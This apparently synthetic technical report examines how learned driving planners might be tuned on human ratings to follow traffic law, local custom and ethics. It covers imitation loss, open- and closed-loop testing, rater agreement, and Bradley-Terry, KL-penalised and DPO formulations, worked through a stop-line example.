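# Encoding traffic law, driving custom and ethics into learned driving planners: the case for top-down alignment and its limits

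## Learned driving planners and the norms they are meant to follow

The planner in an automated car decides the car's path and speed over the next few seconds. Engineers long built planners from hand-written rules and cost calculations, and fed them the output of separate modules that detected other traffic and predicted its movements. A learned planner is instead a neural network, usually trained on recordings of human driving. Besides avoiding obstacles, a good driver follows norms, such as stopping at red lights, letting a bus pull out, and hanging back from a child on a bicycle. Engineers do not write these norms into a learned planner, so it has only what it learned from the recordings. Researchers now ask whether further training, on people's judgements of how the car drives, can supply the rest.

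### What goes in and what comes out

In the dataset from the robotaxi company Waymo described in *WOD-E2E* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2025), for example, the planner receives images from eight cameras covering 360 degrees around the car. It also receives the car's position, speed and acceleration over the past four seconds, sampled four times per second, and a route command, which can only be go straight, go left or go right. It outputs the car's path over the next five seconds as twenty points, four per second. The route command applies at junctions and ramps and doesn't specify lane changes, how to steer around an obstacle, or speed, so the planner must determine these from the images and the car's recent motion.

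Guan, Liu and colleagues (2026) explain in their survey, *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, that the network needs the command because the same view of a junction calls for different actions depending on where the car is going. Some networks output steering and throttle directly. Most now output a trajectory, a list of future positions with their timing, partly because engineers can check it against the road edge and surrounding traffic before a controller acts on it. In *DriveDPO*, Shang, Chen and colleagues (2025) use a variant that chooses from a fixed set of trajectories, which they obtained by clustering human drives. The network assigns a probability to each trajectory, and the car follows the most probable one. This planner can therefore only propose trajectories close to those that humans drove in the data.

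These inputs do not include the traffic law itself. The network receives signs, signals and painted lines as pixels and has to infer what they require from how drivers behaved around them.

### Imitation, and what post-training adds

Imitation learning is training a planner to reproduce what recorded drivers did. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, write the objective as

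$$\min_{\theta}\ \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathcal{L}\big(y_i,\ \pi_\theta(o_i)\big)$$

Here $o_i$ is what the sensors recorded at moment $i$, $y_i$ is what the human driver did next, $\pi_\theta(o_i)$ is the output of the planner with adjustable weights $\theta$, and $\mathcal{L}$ measures how far apart the two are. For a planner that outputs positions, $\mathcal{L}$ is usually a distance. A common choice is the mean squared distance over the $T$ points of the trajectory:

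$$\mathcal{L}(y,\hat y)=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\lVert y_t-\hat y_t\rVert^2$$

Planners built on language models instead encode the trajectory as a string of tokens, and the loss is high when the network assigns the human's tokens a low probability. Either way, training adjusts $\theta$ until the average loss is small. This basic objective has no term for collisions, legality or courtesy.

It also depends heavily on one person's choice. Guan and colleagues point out that a logged trajectory is what one driver did after one particular history of interaction with the surrounding traffic. At a left turn across oncoming cars, a sensible driver might wait, creep forward or go. The recording contains one of these, and the loss penalises the other two. A network that keeps its average loss low by choosing a path between these options may output one that no driver would choose.

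The network after this stage is called the base model. Yang and colleagues define post-training as any later refinement of it that uses supervision beyond the original demonstrations, and they sort the methods into four families. In distillation, the planner copies a stronger teacher. Preference methods use pairs of trajectories with the better one marked. Reinforcement learning uses numerical rewards, which may come from a formula or from a reward model, a network trained to predict how people would rate a trajectory. Test-time refinement picks the best of several outputs while the car is driving, without changing the weights, so it is not strictly training. Most methods that change the weights combine a loss on the new signal with a penalty for straying far from the base model.

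Ratings add information that recordings of driving lack, because raters can judge actions the driver did not take. Waymo's expert raters, for instance, scored three alternative five-second trajectories for the same moment on a scale from 0 to 10.

### Open loop and closed loop

Researchers test planners in two main ways, open-loop and closed-loop, and the results can differ greatly. *DriveE2E* (2025) distinguishes them by what moves the other vehicles and where the planner's observations come from. In an open-loop test, both come from a recording. The planner proposes a trajectory, the test scores it, and the next frame shows where the human driver went, regardless of the proposal. In a closed-loop test, the car follows the plan, the next observation comes from wherever the car ends up, in a simulator or on a real road, and in the usual setup the other vehicles respond. Some tests fall between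 the two. The nuPlan benchmark, which Li, Liu and colleagues (2025) use in *Sequence of Expert*, has one closed-loop mode in which the other cars replay their recorded paths and another in which a simple traffic model moves them.

*LaWanle* (Gao, Gao and colleagues, 2026) found that driving models that plan ordinary 90-degree turns well from recorded frames often fail when they drive such turns in simulation. It tested six published models. Four had scores on NAVSIM, a benchmark that rates a four-second plan made from one recorded frame, and between 86 and 95 per cent of their plans for NAVSIM's turns succeeded. When all six models drove 269 turns in photorealistic simulators, they passed 36 per cent on average, even though the rule for passing was more lenient. The recorded human drives passed between 88 and 100 per cent. The models do worse in simulation partly because small errors carry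 a car into positions that the recordings never covered, where it makes larger errors.

Post-training can inherit the weakness of open-loop scores when it uses them as rewards. *Beyond the Benchmark* (2026) cites evidence that this kind of tuning can increase progress along the route while reducing the safety margin.

Closed-loop testing also matters for norms because much of local custom concerns how road users respond to one another, and recorded traffic cannot respond. According to *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (2026), open-loop scoring therefore punishes aggressive manoeuvres too lightly and rewards defensive ones too much. But closed-loop testing does not by itself check whether a planner obeys any norms. Gao and colleagues counted a turn as passed even if the car ran a red light or crossed a lane marking. That was reasonable, since they wanted to isolate the turning,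 but it means a planner could rank first in their results while breaking the law at every junction.

### Law, custom and ethical principle

Learned driving planners are meant to follow traffic law, driving custom and ethics, which differ in where they come from, what gives them authority and how clearly they can be stated.

Legislatures and road authorities make traffic law, and police, courts and licensing bodies enforce it. It is clearer than driving custom or ethics. For example, a driver must stop before the line at a red light, and a camera can show whether the driver did. But the law doesn't settle every driving decision. *Social Interactions for Autonomous Driving* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of changing lanes in congested traffic, where the law forbids a collision but doesn't specify how a driver should cooperate or compete with others to create a gap.

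Custom fills many of these openings. It consists of what drivers in a place ordinarily do and expect of each other, rather than rules anyone has enacted. For example, a driver on the main road slows to let a car in from the ramp, and the joining driver counts on it. Drivers usually respond to a breach with confusion or a blast of the horn. Custom also varies from place to place. One expert whom Suryana, Calvert and colleagues interviewed for *Reasons and Principles for Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios* (2025) observed that cyclists in the Netherlands and the United States may care equally about avoiding harm and still behave differently at pedestrian crossings. Local drivers can usually recognise a breach of custom at once, but stating the rule is harder.

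Ethical principles, such as avoiding harm and treating people fairly, get their authority from reasons rather than from legislation or popularity. A principle that most drivers ignore may still be right, and no official body can settle a dispute about one. For example, when a parked van hides the pavement, a considerate driver slows down because someone might step out, even though the limit permits more speed and nobody should step out there. One of the interviewed experts asked for this extra margin wherever the view is blocked. Suryana and colleagues argue that such everyday choices deserve more attention than the trolley problem, a philosophical puzzle about whom to sacrifice in an unavoidable crash, which cars will hardly ever face on ordinary trips.

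The lines between law, custom and ethics are not always clear. Suryana and colleagues classed obedience to traffic law among the moral reasons, and several of their experts treated it as a moral baseline. Another expert thought a car should match the speed of the traffic around it, even if that meant breaking the speed limit, when keeping to the limit would raise the risk. The same expert wanted the car to obey the law at roundabouts where local drivers routinely ignore it. *A Concept for Efficient Scalability of Automated Driving* (Ullrich, Buchholz and colleagues, 2025) divides the differences between countries into legal, cultural and ethical ones. Its legal category covers regulation, certification and liability, but it lists tolerance of traffic violations under culture. Anyone who proposes to teach a planner "the norms" first has to decide which kind each norm belongs to, because that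 determines who is competent to judge the result.

These kinds of norm can also conflict in a single scene. Suryana and colleagues presented 18 experts on automated vehicles with a scene in which a car is taking a passenger to an important meeting and will arrive on time if it keeps its speed. It comes up behind a cyclist riding half as fast. Solid double yellow lines forbid crossing into the opposite lane, which is empty, and no passing zone is in sight. By law the car must stay behind the cyclist, but in many places drivers would cross the lines to pass. Wang and colleagues describe a similar habit of crossing a solid white line to get past a car that is waiting to turn.

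Neither course is plainly more ethical. Using an empty lane to pass the cyclist with plenty of room may be kinder than following close behind for a kilometre, and the passenger's appointment counts a little too. But the lines are there because someone judged overtaking on that stretch to be dangerous. The experts consistently put safety first and were flexible about the lines. A planner trained by imitation will tend to do what most drivers in its recordings did, whatever their reasons.

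### Mismatch at a stop line

A mismatch is a difference between what training rewards and what the driving task requires. A red light gives the simplest example. Measure positions along the lane, with the stop line at zero and the junction beyond it. The recorded driver stopped half a metre before the line, at −0.5 m. One plan stops at −1.5 m and another at +0.5 m. Scoring only the resting point, the squared errors are

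$$(-1.5-(-0.5))^2 = 1 \qquad\text{and}\qquad (0.5-(-0.5))^2 = 1$$

The imitation loss is the same for both plans. Only the one that stops at −1.5 m is lawful.

The loss can even rank an unlawful stop above the lawful one. A plan that stops ten centimetres past the line is 0.6 m from the recording, so its squared error is 0.36, which is lower than the lawful plan's. A perfect copy of the human would be lawful, but no trained network copies perfectly. Suppose a planner's stopping points are normally distributed around the human's with a standard deviation of half a metre. It would miss by about 40 centimetres on average and cross the line at roughly one red light in six. By comparison, the lowest average error that Yang and colleagues list for Waymo's collection of rare and difficult scenes is 1.21 m over the first three seconds.

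Shang and colleagues describe the same asymmetry in emergency braking. A plan that runs ahead of the human's trajectory may hit the car in front, while one that lags behind tends to be safe, yet a squared error penalises both equally. *DRIFT* (2026) reports that a planner trained on distance alone occasionally put points slightly outside the road, especially on narrow roads. Its developers added a separate loss that penalises points beyond the road edge or too close to it. Engineers could treat the stop line the same way. This approach requires a boundary that someone can draw on a map, so it can't define when merging becomes rude.

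The recorded human driver sometimes breaks the law. If the driver rolled over the line, the loss is lower when the planner does the same, so imitating the driver more closely makes the planner less lawful.

Driving researchers often use the word more narrowly. In *Model-Based Policy Adaptation for Closed-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025), "objective mismatch" is the gap between minimising imitation error in training and maximising long-run reward on the road. Li and colleagues write that second quantity as

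$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T} r(s_t,a_t)\right]$$

where $s_t$ is the traffic situation at time $t$, $a_t$ is what the planner does in it, and $r$ measures safety, progress and comfort. Law and custom are missing from that list. A planner that maximised $J$ with such an $r$ could roll over the line at an empty junction at no cost, so closing the narrower gap would still leave a mismatch in the wider sense, which counts the norms as part of the task.

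### Two meanings of "top-down"

Proposals to repair mismatch by tuning on human judgement are often called "top-down", a label that two research communities use for nearly opposite methods. Ullrich and colleagues, who write about driving, use "top" to mean the system's final behaviour. Engineers can work from the bottom up by improving part of a planner, for example by swapping in a better pedestrian predictor for one country. They can also work from the top down by judging the planner's final trajectory and training the whole network on that judgement. Ullrich and colleagues count plain imitation as top-down too, since it also trains from the final output. The narrower sense, tuning the whole planner from judgements of its final behaviour, is more useful for questions about norms.

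In machine ethics, the study of how to build moral considerations into computers, a top-down approach starts from a theory. *Artificial Morality* (Allen, Smit and Wallach, 2005) describes an engineer who takes explicit principles, such as a list of duties or a rule to minimise harm, and programs the machine to apply them. In bottom-up approaches, acceptable conduct emerges from learning or trial and error, and Wallach (2007) also includes an engineer's fine-tuning of a system towards a goal. A machine ethicist would therefore call tuning a planner on ratings bottom-up, although driving researchers call it top-down. A rulebook, which is a set of explicit driving rules with an order of priority for when they conflict, is closer to the ethicist's meaning of top-down. From here on, this report uses "top-down" in the driving researchers' sense.

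There are three competing positions on how to make a learned planner follow the norms. Advocates of top-down alignment, including Ullrich and colleagues, hold that people can judge a whole trajectory more easily than they can write down what makes it right, and that tuning a planner on these judgements can incorporate law, custom and ethics together. Advocates of written rules hold that much of what matters is already written down, and that a planner should follow explicit, ranked rules that engineers and courts can inspect. Critics of imitation training hold that the problem originates in the base model, which learned to match recordings instead of learning to drive, and that tuning it afterwards on ratings does not fix this.

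## The case for aligning a planner from the top with human judgement

The concept paper by Ullrich and colleagues presents the fullest version of the top-down position. Most research on automated driving concerns one kind of vehicle in one place, but wide use would mean many kinds of vehicle in many countries. A planner that drove the same way everywhere would do badly in some of them. A defensive car, for example, does well among cautious drivers but makes little progress where everyone pushes in. Training a separate planner from scratch for every country and vehicle would be too expensive, so Ullrich and colleagues propose training one general driving planner, then fine-tuning it once for the country and once for the vehicle.

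### From a general planner to a particular car

The base model learns to drive in a generic simulation, with a full set of high-quality sensors. In *Toward Fully Autonomous Driving*, Ullrich, Buchholz and colleagues (2026) liken this stage to the way a language model first learns the language and only later, in post-training, learns correctness and ethics. They presume that such a base model for driving exists and don't describe how to build it. They also assume that a planner that fails in a general simulation would fail on a real road, and that one that fails with expensive sensors would fail with cheap ones. Both assumptions seem reasonable, but neither implies that a planner that succeeds in simulation will succeed outside it. A simulation also can't be entirely neutral about norms, because its traffic has to keep to one side of the road.

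Human experts then rate the desirability of trajectories in many different scenes, from zero to one. Engineers train a separate reward model on these ratings for each country or group of similar countries, such as the EU. If a pedestrian is standing at the kerb by a crossing, experts in one country might give 0.9 to a trajectory that stops and 0.2 to one that rolls slowly past. In a country where pedestrians expect to wait for a gap, and might be confused by a car that stops, the two ratings could be much closer. Fine-tuning pushes the base model towards trajectories that the local reward model scores highly, using the same general technique that developers use to tune language models on human feedback. A car could switch models when it crosses a border.

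The planner must next be adapted to a real vehicle. Engineers replace the simulation's ideal sensors with the ones the vehicle will have, give the simulated car the real one's handling, and continue training. If the planner gets much worse without a laser scanner, the car needs one. The planner then moves to the real car, where it at first makes plans without controlling the car, and takes control in later tests. A manufacturer working alone could adapt the planner to the vehicle before adapting it to the country.

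Ullrich and colleagues also want cars in service to report situations they had trouble handling. Engineers would sort these by cause (general, specific to a country, or specific to a vehicle) and add them to the matching stage of training. In the 2026 article's example, a Tesla records a dangerous situation in the United States. To adapt the recording for a German planner, software would recreate the scene with German signs and road markings and generate artificial radar and laser data, since the Tesla recorded neither.

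### Why rate driving instead of describing it

The main reason to use ratings is that law, custom and ethics are entangled. To put them into a cost function, a formula that assigns a penalty to each possible trajectory, an engineer needs a weighted term for every consideration, and the right weights change with the scene. In the 2026 article, Ullrich and colleagues describe a street where the road ahead is clear, with a school on the right and a school bus waiting on the left, just after lessons have ended. Children may run out between the parked cars, so the legal speed may be too fast. On a holiday the same street might need no extra caution. An experienced driver sees the danger at a glance, but a cost function would need to take in the time of day, the school calendar and the gaps between parked cars.

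They add that several rules often apply at once in difficult situations, and that people act sensibly without being able to say which rule they followed. Different chains of reasoning may also lead to the same manoeuvre, so working out which one is right can be a waste of effort. A car that had to extract and rank every rule might stop when two of them conflicted. This argument is persuasive for the school street, but much less so for speed limits and stop lines, which are already numbers and lines on a map.

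Another advantage of expert ratings is that people outside engineering can look at a scene, a trajectory and its score, and object if the score seems wrong. Ullrich and colleagues think this would help with public safety arguments and with the human oversight that the law requires. Ratings would also be easier to discuss in public than a table of cost weights. But the public would be inspecting only the training data, and the reward model will score many scenes that no expert has rated. The ratings also come without reasons, and Song, Li and colleagues (2025) complain in *DriveCritic* that nobody can tell what separates a 7 from an 8 in Waymo's rater scores.

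Finally, Ullrich and colleagues argue that a reward model would keep political choices separate from engineering. A country's experts could revise the ratings when its traffic law changed without redesigning the planner, and the ratings would remain if a manufacturer replaced its network. The 2026 article suggests that an international, interdisciplinary group could oversee the country models and pay for them with licence fees. Each country could then debate acceptable risk, and even trolley cases, independently of any manufacturer.

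In practice the separation is harder to keep. In Waymo's rating procedure, described by Xu and colleagues, a machine-learning model first generates up to 64 trajectories for a scene. An automatic step cuts these to a varied set, usually fewer than twelve, and the raters choose three of them to score. If the model never generates the courteous option, no rater can reward it. Waymo also decided how many points to deduct for each kind of fault. Choosing which trajectories raters see and how many points to deduct are partly decisions about norms, and a public body that wanted to control them would have to learn a good deal of engineering.

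### Checking a Sudoku and checking a drive

The most rigorous-sounding argument is that judging a trajectory is easier than finding one. Ullrich and colleagues compare the task to Sudoku. Checking a completed puzzle means confirming that every row, column and block contains each digit once. This takes 27 short checks on an ordinary grid, and the checking time grows only polynomially with grid size. But solving the general puzzle is NP-complete, which means that it is at least as hard as any other problem whose solutions are quick to check. Nobody knows a method that solves all large puzzles quickly. If driving is similar, people should judge trajectories and let the computer search for them.

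But a Sudoku is easy to check because its rules are complete and everyone accepts them. Any two people who check the same grid carefully will get the same result, and they need only the grid to do it. Ullrich and colleagues want ratings because they think nobody can write down complete rules for good driving. The two arguments are in tension, because the harder the norms are to write down, the less a rater's job resembles checking a Sudoku.

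This objection doesn't rule out a weaker claim, that people can often recognise good driving without being able to define it, just as they can hear that a sentence is ungrammatical without knowing the rule. That would be enough for top-down alignment. But it is a claim about human judgement, and complexity theory doesn't support it. It depends on whether raters have the information they need and whether they agree.

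### What a rater needs to see and know

Xu and colleagues gave Waymo's raters twenty-second scenes with camera images, a map, labels on all the other road users and the candidate trajectories drawn in. Raters could move back and forth in time to see how each candidate fitted with what the other road users went on to do. This is useful for spotting collisions, but it has two drawbacks. Recorded traffic can't react to a candidate, so a trajectory that merges early may appear to cut off someone who would have made room. Also, a rater who has watched a cyclist fall knows something the driver couldn't have known, but whether a driver took proper care usually depends on what the driver could foresee.

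The planner also has less information than the rater, because Waymo's dataset gives it no map. If a rater marks a trajectory down because the map shows a lower speed limit and the sign is a kilometre behind the car, the planner has no way to learn what it did wrong.

Poorer displays cause simpler problems. Helou, Dusi and colleagues (2021), in *The Reasonable Crowd*, showed people simulated drives and found that the graphics didn't always make clear whether the car had hit something. They also note that people struggle to judge speed in a simulation. Without a speedometer, a rater can't reliably tell 52 km/h from 58, yet that difference may determine whether the car is breaking the law.

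Raters must also know the local law. *GeoDrive-Bench* (Ma, Xiao and Jiang, 2026) collects similar-looking scenes from six countries where the rules differ. Turning right at a red light, for example, is generally illegal in Japan, Singapore and the United Kingdom but often legal in China and the United States. Raters must get the facts of the scene right too. When Ma, Xiao and Jiang checked the questions that a model had written about these scenes, they found that 11 per cent were incorrect, most often because the model had misread a traffic light. Human raters may misread fewer lights, but their verdicts on legality depend just as much on the light's colour.

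Even a rater with perfect information has to reduce the verdict to a single number. Waymo's raters start from 10 and judge five things. They deduct two points for a fault in safety, legality or reaction time, and one point for unnecessary braking or inefficiency. A car that rolls over the stop line at an empty junction but otherwise drives perfectly therefore scores 8, the same as a lawful car that brakes for no reason and then drives too slowly. Two legal violations would bring a trajectory down to 6, unless the rater chose to deduct more, and 6 is still the lowest score that Xu and colleagues count as safe and feasible. A reward model trained only on the totals can't learn to treat legality as a requirement, because smoother driving can make up for a violation in the score. A separate mark for legality would avoid this, but Ullrich and colleagues propose a single rating.

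### Whether raters agree

Helou and colleagues offer unusually detailed evidence on agreement. They built 92 traffic scenes in simulation and made several drives through each. Sixty-five people with driving experience in North America then watched pairs of drives and chose the one that showed more reasonable behaviour. Each of the 1,682 pairs received about 24 votes on average. If $n_1$ people preferred one drive and $n_2$ the other, the agreement is

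$$a=\frac{|n_1-n_2|}{n_1+n_2}$$

which is 0 for an even split and 1 when everyone agrees. Agreement was above 0.8 for 763 pairs, or 45 per cent. In these pairs more than nine voters in ten chose the same drive. For 326 pairs, or 19 per cent, it was 0.4 or lower, so the larger side had at most seven votes in ten. When two drives differed in how much room they gave a pedestrian on the road, 33 out of 34 people chose the same one. When pedestrians were using a marked crossing, another pair split 13 to 7. The typical (median) rater agreed with the combined verdict 84 per cent of the time.

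The researchers deliberately included difficult pairs, so people would probably agree more than this about everyday driving. But participants were asked which of two drives was more reasonable, which is easier than scoring a single drive, and the scenes had no traffic lights or stop signs. The results are therefore weak evidence of whether people agree on legality.

Written guidance and simple answers seem to help reviewers agree. *CoLT-Drive* (Tang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) asked three reviewers to list the acceptable actions when a strange object appears on the road. The reviewers worked separately from the same written guide and chose from broad actions such as "slow down" and "nudge left". Their lists were identical for 78.5 per cent of 1,768 images. Krippendorff's alpha, which measures agreement after correcting for chance, was 0.825, where 1 would be perfect. That is good agreement,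 but the reviewers needed the guide to reach it and still had to discuss more than a fifth of the images.

Some datasets look more consistent than people are. In *DriveCritic*, Song and colleagues had one author label all 1,166 test pairs, and discarded pairs that were too ambiguous to judge. This makes the labels consistent, but it can't show whether a second expert would agree. *DriveJudge* (2026) still found a substantial number of pairs in the dataset with no clear winner, and removed them because a forced choice would only add noise. Removing them makes sense for testing an automatic judge, but it is a loss for teaching norms, because a planner most needs guidance on close calls between progress and courtesy.

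Averaging the experts' scores doesn't solve the problem either. If half the experts score a trajectory 1 and half score it 0, the average is 0.5, the same as for a trajectory that they all find mediocre. A planner tuned on the average would treat the two alike.

### Does alignment from the top remove mismatches?

Ullrich and colleagues write that top-down alignment of the whole system plays a critical role in "eliminating mismatches", though in their introduction they write more cautiously of mitigating them. In a planner built from separate modules, engineers may train the pedestrian predictor to be accurate on average, even though its accuracy matters most for the one pedestrian who steps into the road. Training the whole network on its final trajectory gives every part the same goal, which can reduce the mismatch between the parts and the whole.

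The claim becomes much stronger if it covers the mismatch between training and the norms. Removing that mismatch would require expert ratings that capture the norms and a reward model that predicts those ratings correctly, even for trajectories that nobody rated. Ullrich and colleagues support their sentence with a study by Codevilla and colleagues of the limits of imitation in driving and work by Eysenbach and colleagues on reinforcement learning with a learned model of the world. Neither tests whether human ratings can teach a planner law, custom or ethics.

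Ullrich and colleagues present an untested concept, with no trained planner, ratings or experiment. They say they can't quantify the efficiency gain because nobody has framed the problem this way before, so there is no baseline. They still expect large gains even if only one manufacturer adopts the plan. The lack of a baseline is a fair reason not to estimate worldwide savings, but experts from two countries could still rate the same few hundred trajectories in a small trial, with one planner tuned on each country's ratings.

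### What remains open, and who has tried

Ullrich and colleagues leave open how to display trajectories so that experts can rate them well, how many scenes and ratings a country's reward model would need, what it would cost to build and maintain, and who would be responsible for it. The work by Helou and colleagues gives some idea of the scale. They collected 40,560 judgements for two small simulated maps where it was always sunny and there were no bicycles. They wanted many opinions on each pair, so a reward model might need fewer judgements, but a whole country has far more kinds of road.

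Ullrich and colleagues regard the division into regions as one of the main challenges. National borders are convenient because laws usually change there, but customs may not. Drivers in a capital may have more in common with drivers in a foreign city than with farmers in their own country. Smaller regions would fit custom better, but each would need its own ratings. Ullrich and colleagues leave open how to measure how similar two places are. They suggest starting with reward models for planning alone before extending the idea to the rest of the system.

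That first step doesn't seem to have happened yet. The publication list on FAU Erlangen-Nuremberg's page *Dr.-Ing. Lars Ullrich* includes no experiment with a country-specific reward model. The 2026 article, which the concept paper already cites as under review, is also conceptual, though it mentions a study of motion prediction in which fine-tuning for each setting worked better than training on many settings at once. This supports local tuning, but predicting where other cars will go is a different task from judging how one's own car should behave.

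Other groups have built parts of the plan. Xu and colleagues report that the Poutine planner used Waymo's rater score as its reward, so expert ratings can at least serve as a training signal. *DriveReward* (2026) trains a model with about a billion parameters to assess trajectories, but only for driving in general. No group appears to have published a reward model for the norms of one country.

The closest related work is the second half of the project by Ma and colleagues, which uses a different method. They compiled a handbook of traffic rules for China, India, Japan, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States, covering 13 kinds of situation where the countries differ. During training, one copy of a vision-language model (a network that takes images and text) receives the relevant country's entries, with the country's name removed. A second copy receives only the scene and the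 question, and learns to give the same answers as the first. After training, the second copy does at least as well without the handbook as the original model did when given the relevant rule.

This supports Ullrich and colleagues on one point, because the right answer for similar scenes depends on the country, and the untuned models did much better on some countries than on others. But the local knowledge came from written rules, and the handbook also covered how strictly drivers in each country follow them. A single model handled all six countries. The result suggests that quite a lot of what separates one country's driving from another's can be written down. It doesn't show that a planner could do without human ratings, because the model answered multiple-choice questions and did not drive.

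## How feedback changes a planner, and what the experiments achieved

Experts can rate single trajectories, as Ullrich and colleagues propose, or compare them in pairs. Either kind of judgement affects the car's driving only by changing the network's weights. The mathematics is the same as for tuning language models, except that the network produces a trajectory instead of a written answer, and it shows when tuning can correct a bad driving habit.

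### From votes to a reward

Suppose a car is approaching a stop sign at an empty junction. One plan stops before the line, and another rolls slowly over it. Engineers show both to many raters, and 80 per cent prefer the lawful plan. The usual way to turn such votes into numbers is the Bradley-Terry model, which gives every trajectory a reward $r$ and assumes that the votes depend only on the difference between two rewards:

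$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid o)=\frac{e^{r(o,y_1)}}{e^{r(o,y_1)}+e^{r(o,y_2)}}=\sigma\big(r(o,y_1)-r(o,y_2)\big)$$

Here $o$ is the scene, $y_1$ and $y_2$ are the two trajectories, and $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$ turns any number into a probability. Equal rewards give an even split. An 80 per cent majority requires a reward gap of $\ln(0.8/0.2)=\ln 4\approx 1.39$.

Nobody can observe these rewards directly, so engineers train a reward model $r_\phi$ to predict the votes. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, write its loss as

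$$\mathcal{L}(\phi)=-\mathbb{E}\big[\log\sigma\big(r_\phi(o,y_w)-r_\phi(o,y_l)\big)\big]$$

where $y_w$ is the trajectory a rater preferred and $y_l$ the one the rater rejected. In the stop-sign example, a reward model that gives both plans the same reward has an average loss of 0.69. At a gap of 1.39 the loss falls to 0.50. At a gap of 3 it is back up to 0.65, because the model is now far too confident about the fifth of the votes that went the other way. Training therefore settles on the gap that reproduces the vote.

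The gap measures how many raters agree, not how much the matter is worth. In the study by Helou and colleagues, raters voted 33 to 1 about room for a pedestrian, which corresponds to a gap of 3.5, and split 13 to 7 at a marked crossing, which corresponds to a gap of only 0.6. If raters agree about a small matter of comfort and disagree about a serious legal one, comfort gets the larger reward.

Pairwise comparisons also leave the overall level of the reward undetermined. Rafailov and colleagues show that adding the same amount to the reward of every trajectory in a scene doesn't change the predicted votes. If a rater compares two unlawful plans, they can only prefer one or call it a tie, so the reward model learns only how the two compare. Scores on a fixed scale, like Waymo's, can record that both are bad.

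### Reward against habit

The next step is to tune the planner towards high rewards. Maximising the reward alone would be risky, because the reward model may badly misjudge trajectories unlike those it was trained on. Engineers therefore subtract a penalty for moving away from the base model:

$$\max_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[r_\phi(o,y)\big]-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid o)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid o)\big)$$

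In this formula, $\pi_\theta(y\mid o)$ is the probability that the tuned planner gives to trajectory $y$, and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the base model. The Kullback-Leibler divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how much the two models' probabilities differ, and is zero when they are identical. The coefficient $\beta$ sets how heavily the formula penalizes departures from the base model. A planner that chooses from a fixed list of trajectories computes these probabilities directly, and one that writes a trajectory as a string of tokens can multiply the probabilities of the tokens.

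The best possible solution to this problem has a simple form:

$$\pi^*(y\mid o)=\frac{1}{Z(o)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid o)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(o,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

The tuned probability is the base probability multiplied by $e^{r/\beta}$, and $Z(o)$ rescales the results so that they add up to one. When there are only two plans, $Z$ cancels and the formula becomes a statement about odds:

$$\frac{\pi^*(\text{stop})}{\pi^*(\text{roll})}=\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\text{stop})}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\text{roll})}\times e^{(r_{\text{stop}}-r_{\text{roll}})/\beta}$$

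Suppose most drivers in the recordings rolled over the line, so the base model stops only 10 per cent of the time, or at odds of 1 to 9. The raters' gap of $\ln 4$ multiplies these odds by $4^{1/\beta}$.

| $\beta$ | Odds multiplied by | Tuned planner stops | Tuned planner rolls |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 31% | 69% |
| 0.5 | 16 | 64% | 36% |
| 0.25 | 256 | 97% | 3% |

At $\beta=1$, the car still rolls over the line more than two times in three, even though four in five raters want it to stop, because the base model's tendency to roll counts alongside the raters' votes. The car would stop 80 per cent of the time, matching the raters, only if the base model had chosen the two plans equally often.

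The penalty keeps the planner from going further. Moving from 10 to 31 per cent raises the average reward by 0.29, with a divergence of 0.16. Moving from 10 to 97 per cent would raise the reward by 1.20, but the divergence would be 2.08, so at $\beta=1$ the penalty would exceed the gain. At $\beta=0.25$ the penalty for the same move is only 0.52, so the move is worth making.

Rarer behaviour needs stronger tuning. If the base model stopped only once in a thousand times, even $\beta=0.25$ would raise the stopping rate to just 20 per cent. A manoeuvre that the base model never produces stays at zero probability, however strongly raters prefer it.

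The effect of tuning also depends on how the car uses the probabilities. A planner that always follows its most probable trajectory, like the one Shang and colleagues built, would roll over the line every time before tuning. It would still do so every time after tuning at $\beta=1$, because the probability of stopping would be only 31 per cent. With $\beta$ below about 0.63, that probability would exceed one half, and the car would stop every time.

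Choosing a small $\beta$ to remedy this also lets the planner depart from good habits, such as keeping a steady distance from the car in front. It amplifies the reward model's errors as much as the raters' real preferences. Halving $\beta$ has the same effect as doubling every reward, so engineers cannot copy a value from another project. The formula also describes the result of perfect optimisation, but real training stops earlier, and changing the weights for one junction changes the planner's behaviour at others too.

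### Tuning on pairs directly

Rafailov and colleagues found a way to do without a separate reward model. If the formula above gives the best planner for a reward, it can also be turned round to give the reward for which a planner is best:

$$r(o,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid o)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid o)}+\beta\log Z(o)$$

The term with $Z$ would be very expensive to calculate, because it involves every possible trajectory. But it is the same for both members of a pair, so it vanishes from their difference. Substituting this expression into the Bradley-Terry loss gives direct preference optimisation, or DPO:

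$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}=-\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid o)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid o)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid o)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid o)}\right)\right]$$

Training starts with two copies of the base model, one of which stays frozen as a reference. Each update adjusts the other copy, the planner, to make the preferred trajectory in a pair more probable and the rejected one less probable. The update is larger when the planner has so far shifted toward the rejected trajectory. Because the pairs are fixed in advance, the planner doesn't have to generate new trajectories during training.

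DPO measures improvement over the base model, so its loss can reach its minimum on a pair while the planner still favours the wrong behaviour. In the stop-sign example at $\beta=1$, this happens when the probability of stopping has risen from 10 to 31 per cent and the probability of rolling has fallen from 90 to 69. If each change is expressed as a ratio to the base model's probability, the difference between the logarithms of the two ratios then equals the raters' 1.39.

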